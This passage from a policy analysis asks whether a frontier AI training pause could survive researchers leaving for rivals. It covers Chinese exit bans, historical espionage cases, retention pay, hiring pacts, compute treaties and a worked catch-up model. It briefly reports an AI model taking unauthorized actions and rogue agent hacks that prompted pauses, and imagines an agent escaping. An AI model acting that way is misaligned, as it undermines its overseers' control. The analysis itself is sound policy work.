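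By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies in China, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed permission to travel abroad, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Officials choose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country as well as their seniority and employer. Previously, some engineers had to report their trips but did not always need approval. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* added that companies were asking top researchers to surrender their passports, but this is less certain because the Bloomberg text describes only the need for approval.

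According to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the controls had been extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who needed approval even for short trips. This was not a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone on the list. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) cites the same report as saying that Beijing plans to add more people over time.

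An exit ban can affect people who have already moved abroad, as it did two founders of Manus. The company, which makes AI agents, began in China and relocated to Singapore, and Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying it. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency summoned the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Reuters reported in *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026) that they could still travel within China.

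According to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), the agency prohibited the purchase in April and ordered everyone involved to withdraw. By August, Manus was leaving Meta to become independent again (Stanciuc, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*, 2026). China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao, have taken back control. It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji can now leave China.

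The exit bans worked because both men went to the meeting. Other founders who have moved abroad will probably be slower to accept such an invitation. Also, the bans were only part of the pressure on Meta, so the case does not show that holding two people was enough to undo a $2 billion deal.

### China's new exit regulation

A Chinese regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 explicitly lets officials stop people from leaving the country over technology. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to impose exit bans on Chinese citizens who break rules on export control or the import and export of technology in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Bans on people who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security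 last six months to three years, but the technology provision sets no time limit.

Officials must normally give the person written reasons for the ban and explain how to challenge it. Article 6 lets them withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Someone might therefore learn of a ban only at the airport, without being told the reason.

The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) write that the provision requires a violation, so officials cannot use it against someone merely because of their job or employer. But they advise companies to check carefully when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. They also ask whether a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. If it could, a researcher might break the rules by describing an unreleased training method to a foreign lab.

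China's internet regulator has tried to reassure the public that the regulation targets people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the categories "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China uses them only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues that the decree violates the right to leave a country.

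There may not have been any such cases yet. As of 6 November, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company, had found neither detailed rules for applying the technology provision nor a report of its use. The travel approvals Bloomberg described began before the regulation and do not seem to depend on a violation, so they probably affect more AI researchers than the provision does.

China's investment rules, in force since July, also limit companies' ability to send technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Two decrees from April 2026 allow exit bans on employees of foreign companies that help enforce sanctions against China, The Jerusalem Post reported. American limits on working for Chinese companies could therefore expose some foreign companies' staff in China to exit bans.

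These controls would do little to protect a pause by one Chinese lab, because its researchers could still move to another lab in Beijing or Hangzhou. They would be much more useful if every Chinese lab had paused and only foreign ones were still training. Even then, engineers who want international careers may leave before they are senior enough to be put on the list, as Bloomberg pointed out. A government that announced exit controls shortly before a pause could cause a rush of departures.

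### Fuchs, Khan and Qian

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, worked on the atomic bomb in Britain and then at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He passed secrets to the Soviet Union from 1941 to 1949, including details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of that design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program one or two years.

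Klaus Fuchs passed repeated security checks and kept his job while he spied for the Soviet Union, so neither an exit ban nor a noncompete would have stopped him. He confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, of which he served nine. A researcher who disagreed with a pause could likewise stay at the lab and send its results to a rival.

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering company in 1972 that worked for URENCO, a British, Dutch and German group that enriched uranium with centrifuges. In 1974 he spent 16 days at the group's plant in Almelo, where he helped translate secret centrifuge designs although he lacked the clearance for them. His employer became suspicious and moved him to other work in October 1975, but that December he went to Pakistan on holiday and never returned. By 1978 Pakistan had enriched uranium with centrifuges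 based on those designs, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The Netherlands might have arrested Khan before he left. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly served with the summons. A government that has the power to hold a scientist may choose not to use it because it cares more about intelligence or good relations with another country.

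The United States made the opposite mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military. In 1950 the government revoked his clearance over alleged Communist ties, which he denied. When he decided to return to China, officials detained him for about two weeks. They then kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, even though the immigration service had ordered his deportation.

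Qian left the United States in 1955, after talks in which China released captured American airmen, and went on to lead China's missile programme. China's first missile, launched in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet design, so Soviet help mattered too. But Qian could still train engineers and organize a large programme. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, called his expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Without the accusation, Qian might have stayed in California.

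These failures are famous, and scientists who kept their secrets get less attention. At its peak, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people, and historians have identified only a handful of spies among them. Even when nearly everyone keeps a secret, though, one person in the right position may be enough to give it away.

### Restraint without exit control

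Governments can also hold back research without restricting the researchers. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private money, move to another country or change fields.

Some scientists did leave, including Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell researcher in San Francisco, who moved to Cambridge in England. But he announced his move in July, before Bush's decision, so uncertainty about what the government would do may have been enough to drive him away.

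In *Research Policy and the Mobility of US Stem Cell Scientists* (2006), Aaron Levine found that American stem-cell scientists were more likely to get job offers from abroad than biomedical scientists in less contested fields. This suggests that foreign institutions saw an opportunity, but the offers don't show that scientists left. Scientists in a hot field also get offers regardless of government policy.

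The policy slowed American research for a while. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared American papers on human embryonic stem cells with those in a similar new field, and estimated that output fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, largely because of scientists at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners.

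Other money became available at home. In 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research over about ten years, and in 2009 President Barack Obama lifted Bush's restrictions. Scientists could continue the work without emigrating, which probably kept many of them in the country but weakened the restraint. An AI pause that covered only federally funded work, or only one state's labs, would have the same problem.

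Stem-cell research needed far less equipment than frontier AI. A biologist with a modest grant could continue in Cambridge or Singapore, while a researcher who left a paused AI lab would need a large data centre. The stem-cell case therefore probably overstates how quickly departing AI researchers could resume their work, though not how eagerly other countries would recruit them.

### Company and state compared

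The table compares a California AI company's powers with those of the American and Chinese governments.

| | California company | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can it stop? | People who misuse its trade secrets, but almost nobody who simply joins a rival | People with classified information or restricted data from revealing it, and Americans from certain foreign work | Citizens who break technology-export rules, and selected AI staff who lack approval to travel |
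| For how long? | As long as the information stays secret | Often for life for secrecy, and 30 months or permanently for some former intelligence staff | No fixed limit on the technology ground |
| By what penalty? | Damages and court orders | Prison, up to life for giving restricted data to a foreign country | Refusal at the border, and possible prosecution for the underlying offence |
| At what cost? | Legal fees and a worse reputation with recruits | Slower research, constitutional challenges and the loss of people it wrongly suspects | Talent that leaves early, wary investors and criticism over human rights |

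Governments created nearly all these powers to keep rivals behind, and used them while racing them. The United States had a few atomic bombs at the end of 1945 and about 18,600 nuclear weapons by 1960, and a secrecy law applied throughout the build-up. That law, which Congress passed in 1946, also cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, which encouraged Britain to build its own bomb. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos went home with what they remembered, and one of them, William Penney, led the team that tested Britain's first bomb in 1952.

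China's travel limits have a similar purpose. Bloomberg described them as a way to protect the country's technology and catch up with the United States. A government that can keep its researchers and their methods at home loses less by racing, because foreign competitors learn less from its progress. It may then be less interested in a pause than a government whose scientists can leave.

Secrecy would also make a pause harder to check. Researchers are among the people most likely to notice if their lab secretly restarts training, and a lifelong duty of silence could stop them from telling anyone outside. Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, revealed his country's weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986. Israel imprisoned him for 18 years, then barred him from leaving the country after his release in 2004 and has renewed the ban many times since.

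## What could keep researchers in place during a pause

Most of the laws covered so far punish researchers for leaving or for what they reveal afterwards. A pause could also rely on measures that give them a reason to stay or ensure they have nowhere else to continue the work. The table shows which of the five conditions each measure could break.

| Measure | Condition it could break | Who could adopt it | Main cost |
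|---|---|---|---|
| Pause roles and safety work | Researchers want to leave | Any lab | Planning, and compute for the new projects |
| Paid leave | Researchers want to leave | Any lab | Salaries without any work in return |
| Share buy-backs | Researchers want to leave | A lab with plenty of cash | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more |
| No-hire agreements | They can do similar work elsewhere | Labs, probably with government approval | Lower pay and less choice for researchers |
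| A conditional pledge | A capable lab is outside the pause | Researchers | Jobs and visas |
| Compute thresholds and licences | The new lab has the compute it needs | Governments | Inspections, and the benefits of stronger models |
| Limits on research | They can do similar work elsewhere | Governments | Lost science and close monitoring of researchers |

### Pause roles and safety work

A pause role is a project or team that an employee agrees in advance to join if the lab stops frontier training. For example, a pretraining researcher might study how a model's goals change during training. Everyone would know what to work on from the first day of the pause, so few people would be idle while managers found them work.

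Planning these roles takes little effort, but the plans may be wrong. A lab that paused because an agent had escaped would mostly need security engineers, while one that paused because it could no longer understand its models' reasoning would need people who study what happens inside them. Software companies often move staff between very different teams, so a lab could probably adjust its plans within weeks.

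Staff also need to know how the pause will end. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in 2026, each team had to meet security criteria before it could return, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Moving researchers to safety work has drawbacks that putting them on leave does not. Researchers who keep experimenting have newer findings to take to a rival. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and a lab might continue much of its old work and call it safety research.

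A LessWrong post, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, proposes that the company put all its resources into safety for three months and let outsiders verify this. Its author thinks rivals could not catch up much in that time. In the earlier example, a rival needs four months to use what departing researchers bring, so a three-month pause would end before their departure could defeat it. One commenter objected that a lab can make this gesture only once and that it would probably not lead to a global pause. Staff might also be harder to persuade a second time, especially if the first pause had achieved little.

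### What paid leave would cost

If a lab sent 300 capabilities researchers home on full pay for six months, at an assumed $2 million a year each, it would spend $300 million. That is 30% of Axios' $1 billion estimate for one frontier training run.

The leave looks cheaper when compared with a lab's whole budget. In a letter reprinted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August 2026 that their companies were investing "tens of billions of dollars" in AI. If one lab spends $20 billion a year, a full year of leave would take 3% of that. Idle chips could easily cost more than staff on leave. Reflection AI pays $150 million a month for its data centre space, which would come to $900 million over six months.

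The lab was already paying these salaries, so it mainly loses six months of work. But a few very highly paid researchers could make the bill much larger. Ten researchers with packages worth $200 million each, spread over four years, would cost $500 million a year, almost as much as the other 300 together.

California staff could still resign during their leave, so a lab could offer a bonus to everyone still employed at the end of the pause. A rival would have to match that bonus to hire them. Neither the leave nor the bonus would do much to keep people who mainly want to build and release things, like the founders of Character.AI. Six months of leave would also give colleagues plenty of time to plan a company together.

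### Shares that lose value

A lab could protect its staff from a fall in the share price by buying back their shares or by replacing promised shares with cash. These would have different effects on the researcher in the earlier example, who owned $4 million of shares and was due to receive another $4 million of shares over two years.

If the lab buys the shares the researcher already owns at their pre-pause price, the researcher has less reason to oppose the pause. But they have no more reason to stay, and they now have $4 million in cash to help start a company. It would be better to replace the promised shares with $4 million in cash, paid on the dates the shares were due, because the researcher would lose any unpaid money by leaving.

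For 300 such researchers, the cash would total $1.2 billion over two years. If the pause halved the share price, the lab would save shares worth $600 million, leaving a net cost of about $600 million. Other shareholders would bear that cost on top of their own losses from the pause, and might well object. A lab would therefore find it easier to change how it pays people before it needs to pause. Researchers who expect the shares to rise sharply would probably want more cash in exchange for giving them up.

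### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

Governments have, on a much larger scale, paid scientists not to take dangerous knowledge elsewhere. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it had an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, many of whom lost their government work or took large pay cuts. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid these scientists to do civilian research. A similar centre in Kyiv began funding projects in 1995.

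GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the centres worked. Scientists proposed projects, such as research on cancer drugs or reactor safety, and their own governments had to approve them. American officials and scientists then checked each proposal for scientific merit and military uses. They turned down a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4 a day.

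The centres reached only some of the people they were meant for. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, and three-quarters of them did so for four and a half months or less. The agreements did not let auditors track what the scientists did for the rest of the year. A lab that put its researchers on leave would know just as little about how they spent their time.

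For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes to assess whether Western grants made scientists less willing to help hostile states. Half had received such grants. About a fifth of all respondents would consider working in a "rogue" state, meaning Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Ball, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that 12% of grant recipients would consider it, compared with 25% of those who had never received a grant. Most respondents supported controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

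These numbers may overstate the effect of the grants. Scientists who won them might already have had better prospects at home or closer ties to the West. The survey also measured what people would consider, which is very different from what they would do. Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the survey's researchers out of its institutes, so they probably missed many of the nuclear specialists who mattered most. Ball carried out the survey under contract to the State Department office that managed American policy on the centres, according to a White House assessment.

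Few scientists seem to have sold their secrets in the 1990s. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reports that tens of thousands of weapons workers had left their laboratories to try working as traders and handymen. But the record is far from complete. About 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and according to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nobody knew how many had gone to countries suspected of wanting such weapons.

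Knowledge could also spread without any scientist moving. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that former Soviet institutes were increasingly training foreign specialists on site. In 1998 the Russian government closed one such course in St Petersburg for Iranian students. An AI researcher on leave could advise a rival without taking a job there, although this would usually break their contract.

A related American programme paid many of the wrong people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 Department of Energy projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists on them had never claimed any weapons experience. About 970 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. A government fund for paused AI labs could also pay for new capabilities researchers,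 unless it covered only people the labs employed before the pause.

By about 2011, the Moscow centre had spent more than $850 million on some 76,000 scientists, or roughly $11,000 per scientist over 17 years, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. The 300 AI researchers in the leave example would cost $850 million in 17 months. Soviet scientists were also cheap to keep because their economy had collapsed, whereas a paused lab would have to bid against some of the richest companies in the world.

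### Agreements not to hire

Labs could promise not to hire each other's researchers during a pause. Among labs that had all paused, this would achieve little, because someone who moved between them still could not do frontier training. A promise from a lab that was still training would help much more, but that lab would have the most to gain from hiring.

The case that the US government brought against Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar in September 2010 shows the legal risk. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements* describes five agreements, each between two companies. In four, both companies agreed not to cold-call each other's staff, and in the fifth Google agreed not to cold-call Intuit's. Apple and Google each put the other on an internal list of companies that recruiters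 were not to contact. Staff could still apply for jobs themselves.

The government sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition, according to the Federal Register (2010). The companies settled at once and accepted a five-year ban on agreements not to compete for staff. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe also agreed to pay $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees.

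The Department of Justice objected that the agreements had no limits on place, job, product or time, which made them broader than any collaboration between the companies could require. Labs could make a much narrower promise, covering only pretraining researchers for six months. But they would have to connect it to a lawful collaboration, and a court might see the pause itself as an agreement between competitors to produce less. A lab that independently decided not to recruit from a paused competitor would face less legal risk, since section 1 applies only to agreements.

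Government approval could reduce the legal risk. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests an industry group modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some antitrust protection for voluntary agreements that the government approves. The group would share safety practices and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays. Hammond does not mention hiring. If the government added a no-hire clause, researchers would have lower wages and fewer choices.

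### A pledge to stop together

Researchers' freedom to leave could also help support a pause. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, from May 2026, proposes that each researcher promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months once at least N people at every frontier lab have made the same promise, without specifying either number. Those who signed could take a holiday or unpaid leave, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

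Researchers could sign a pledge to stop work on a website that would check where they worked but keep their names secret unless enough people signed. Until then, the website would publish only the number of signers at each lab, without naming the lab. Nobody would have to take a risk alone, and researchers could see how close they were to stopping together.

The labs listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring signatures at all of them would prevent researchers from defeating the stoppage just by moving to a lab where nobody had stopped, but it would also let the least willing lab block the stoppage.

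The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show how difficult that could be. A copy of the list from 28 July 2026 has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Only 18 names remain for all other companies combined, so xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had at most 18 between them. If N were 20, the pledge would fail even if everyone who signed the statement also signed the pledge.

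Many of the statement's signatories would not make the pledge, since the statement does not commit them to stop work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". The people most willing to make the pledge are also probably the least likely to undermine a pause by joining a rival.

Keeping the promise could harm the researchers who made it. A researcher who stopped work against their manager's wishes might be fired, and a fired researcher on an H-1B, a common American work visa, would have 60 days to find another sponsor. Chinese researchers could attract unwelcome attention from their government. The author also sees no way to check a work email address without some risk of alerting the employer, so even an unsuccessful pledge could expose its signers.

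One commenter questioned whether a walkout would slow progress much if capability depends mainly on compute and data. The author replied that labs still need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout may not be able to have a major effect for much longer. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks people should not wait for others. He argues that AI has become so dangerous that continuing capabilities research at a frontier lab is irrational, and that each person or lab that stops makes it easier for the next. If he is right, researchers don't need a threshold, though few seem to have acted on his advice.

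### Rules that follow the chips

A company's promise to pause binds only that company. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, after the pauses of summer 2026, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A law could require a licence for every training run above a certain size. Researchers who left OpenAI to found a company would then need the same licence as OpenAI for a run of that size.

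A licence would be relatively easy to enforce against most spin-out labs, because they rent chips from a few large companies that could report unusually big customers. In November Amodei proposed a different kind of rule, a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as one of five principles for AI legislation. A national law could cover new labs as well as old ones, but researchers could still take their knowledge to a country without one.

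Treaty proposals are meant to close that gap. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposes a ban on developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute, and an international agency to enforce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a more detailed plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training for decades if necessary.

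The plan measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

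These limits would leave a spin-out lab with very little computing power. Scher and colleagues (2025) calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, about two years to reach 10²⁴, and about six years to match the training of DeepSeek-V3. Even if the founders remembered everything their old lab had discovered, they could still be unable to use most of it before a fairly long pause ended.

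Hidden chips are the obvious weakness. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities, which may be too slow for a pause that starts in an emergency. The plan would also impose costs on industry and financial markets, sacrifice useful AI abilities and take away the United States' lead.

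### Restricting the research itself

A limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a training run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP could achieve what now takes 10²⁴ (10²⁴ / 3⁴), and 16 unmonitored H100s could finish it in about nine days. A single discovery can also match years of gradual progress. The transformer alone reportedly cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

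Departing researchers could speed up this decline by spreading the paused lab's most efficient methods. The plan therefore prohibits research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to enforce, though it would still allow specialized systems such as self-driving cars. A researcher who changed employers could not lawfully continue the prohibited work in any member country, even from memory or with a few chips. This is the only measure here that directly restricts the use of tacit knowledge.

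Governments would check on researchers through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower reports. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Zeki's count of 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies fits that estimate. However, many more people could learn those skills during a decades-long halt.

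The most serious objection is that a government could abuse the power to decide what scientists may study and to monitor them. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, but argue that the current course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unrivalled power. But a government could misuse its powers even if the treaty succeeded. Scher and colleagues propose keeping the powers narrow, sharing control between countries and making the process transparent, which would be hard to guarantee in a coalition that includes China.

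They also admit that limiting research is normally a bad idea and would hold back some useful science. The forbidden work would be difficult to define, since a method that makes training cheaper might help a medical model as much as a general one. A ban could also encourage researchers to leave if an important country stayed outside the treaty and welcomed them.

The plan works best if governments adopt it before AI can do much AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a treaty signed now might need those controls from the start. Without them, a few departing researchers could use existing models to search for methods that need less compute.

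## Which pauses survive: a worked test

A departing researcher who takes a method to a rival saves it time, since the rival would probably have found something as good eventually. A spin-out lab is different because it has to build almost everything before it can use what its founders know. With rough numbers for each case, we can test which pauses would survive the loss of staff. Many of the inputs are assumptions, so the results are more useful for showing what matters most than for predicting dates.

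### The sum for a spin-out lab

A spin-out lab must raise money (M months), obtain compute (C), rebuild its old lab's methods (B) and train a model as good as the one the incumbents had when they stopped (T). It then has to cover the remaining distance to the self-improvement threshold. If the incumbents were D months from the threshold when they began a pause of P months, they will reach it after P + D months. The departures matter only if the new lab gets there sooner:

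M + C + B + T + D < P + D

This assumes that the new lab covers the last stretch as fast as the incumbents would, which is optimistic for a small company. D then cancels out, so the new lab has to catch up before the pause ends. If its first large model went straight past the threshold, the D on the left would disappear and the lab would have D more months to spare.

### What a carried improvement is worth

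An existing rival already has money and chips, so departing researchers mainly save it research time. Suppose they bring a method that gets the same result with k times less compute, while the field as a whole reduces the compute needed by a factor of r every year. After m months, the field's own progress amounts to a factor of r^(m/12). Setting that equal to k gives the time saved:

m = 12 × ln(k) / ln(r)

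If k is 1.5 and r is 3, the researchers save their new employer about 4.4 months. If r is 10, they save it only about 2.1 months, because in a fast-moving field the employer would soon have found an equal improvement without them.

Now suppose the rival is G months behind the paused lab. With the researchers' help it is G − m months behind, or level if m is larger than G. It could go ahead only by combining the method with others that the paused lab lacks. The pause holds if the remaining gap is at least as long as the pause, P. So departures change the outcome only when G is between P and P + m. A closer rival would overtake the paused lab without the researchers, and a more distant one would not overtake it during the pause even with their help.

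*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates to give the most recent estimate of r, 0.92 log points a year. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 (e^0.92) each year, and a 1.5-fold improvement equals 5.3 months of progress. The main estimate in the pool measures the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, so it is weaker evidence about training.

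Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' capabilities with their training compute and estimates about 6 times a year, or 9 among the models with the best algorithms. The highest figure is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how much less training compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached.

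| Estimate | r | Months saved if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (range 1.5–7.5) | 5.3 (range 2.4–11.6) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | 6 | 2.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | 9 (range 3–40) | 2.2 (range 1.3–4.4) |
| MIRI | 60 | 1.2 |

These studies measure somewhat different things. The research group Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold. It also suspects that much of the progress comes from better data, and relatively little from new algorithms. Researchers can describe a good dataset to a new employer but can't lawfully take it with them.

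The rate may also have risen this year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published on how well its models predict unseen code before any later training. The prediction error had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but since February 2026 it has been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the whole acceleration came from better efficiency, and the error falls by a similar amount each time efficiency doubles, the 5.3 months would shrink to about three weeks.

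That is probably too extreme, because the error also falls when a lab uses more compute. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the jump came from OpenAI solving a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applying two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of spare compute. If so, the jump won't last. But a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The cases that follow use 2.5, which may be too low.

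### Four pauses

The other inputs are these, and all of them are assumptions:

- The incumbents are six months from the threshold when they stop.
- Researchers leave after one month and bring a 1.5-fold improvement that their new employer lacks.
- A fast spin-out lab needs one month to raise money, four to get chips, four to rebuild its methods and three to train. That makes a year, which is quicker than xAI managed with Musk's money.
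- A slow one needs 6, 12, 8 and 4 months, or 30 in total.
- When one company pauses alone, its nearest rival is three months behind. When all the US incumbents pause, the nearest rival is Chinese and needs a year to catch up.

The last figure is the AI Futures Project's estimate for a complete American halt. It is longer than the four to eight months by which China trails because that lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, while a pause depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The catch-up time is harder to estimate than the lag.

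The table gives the month, counted from the start of the pause, in which each group would cross the threshold.

| Pause | Paused labs | Nearest rival, unaided | Nearest rival, with leavers | Fast spin-out | Slow spin-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, six weeks | 7.4 | 9 | 7 | 19 | 37 |
| All US incumbents, one year | 18 | 18 | 12.7 | 19 | 37 |
| All US incumbents, three years | 42 | 18 | 12.7 | 19 | 37 |
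| Three years, with compute limits on everyone | 42 | 60 | 55 | 55 or later | 55 or later |

If **one company pauses for six weeks**, no spin-out lab comes close to catching up. Without the departing researchers, the existing rival would also stay behind. If they bring it level with where the paused lab stopped as soon as they arrive, it crosses the threshold less than two weeks before the paused lab does, but few of them could change jobs that quickly.

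The table treats the six weeks as a complete stop, but Anthropic has delayed only the pretraining of its next model. Using its own model of how AI progress will accelerate, the AI Futures Project estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while the company's other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this slightly understates the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If that is right, departing researchers could undo very little, because the pause gains so little time.

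Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, could matter more because it would apply to one model after another. If the company kept it up throughout the acceleration, Lifland expects it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same AI Futures Project model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

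**All US incumbents for a year.** Departures could decide the outcome of this pause. The Chinese lab ties with the paused labs if nobody joins it, and wins by more than five months if the departing researchers bring what the table assumes. They might save it even more time, because fewer people in the field would be looking for improvements while the American labs were paused. If ln(r) fell by half, the same method would save 10.6 months. But most American researchers who want to keep working would presumably rather join a new lab at home than move to China, and export controls could make the move a crime.

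A slow spin-out lab has no chance of winning. The fast one misses by a month, which is far less than the uncertainty in any of the estimate's inputs, and it would win by five months if its first large model passed the threshold.

**All US incumbents for three years.** This pause fails even without departures, because the Chinese lab crosses the threshold in month 18. Departures only bring the failure forward to about month 13. Both spin-out labs also cross the threshold within the three years if they can get the chips. The AI Futures Project points out that during an international agreement, chips not used for capabilities research would pile up, so progress could be very fast once the agreement ended. A pause this long has the same problem, and the paused labs might need far less than six months to reach the threshold after it ended.

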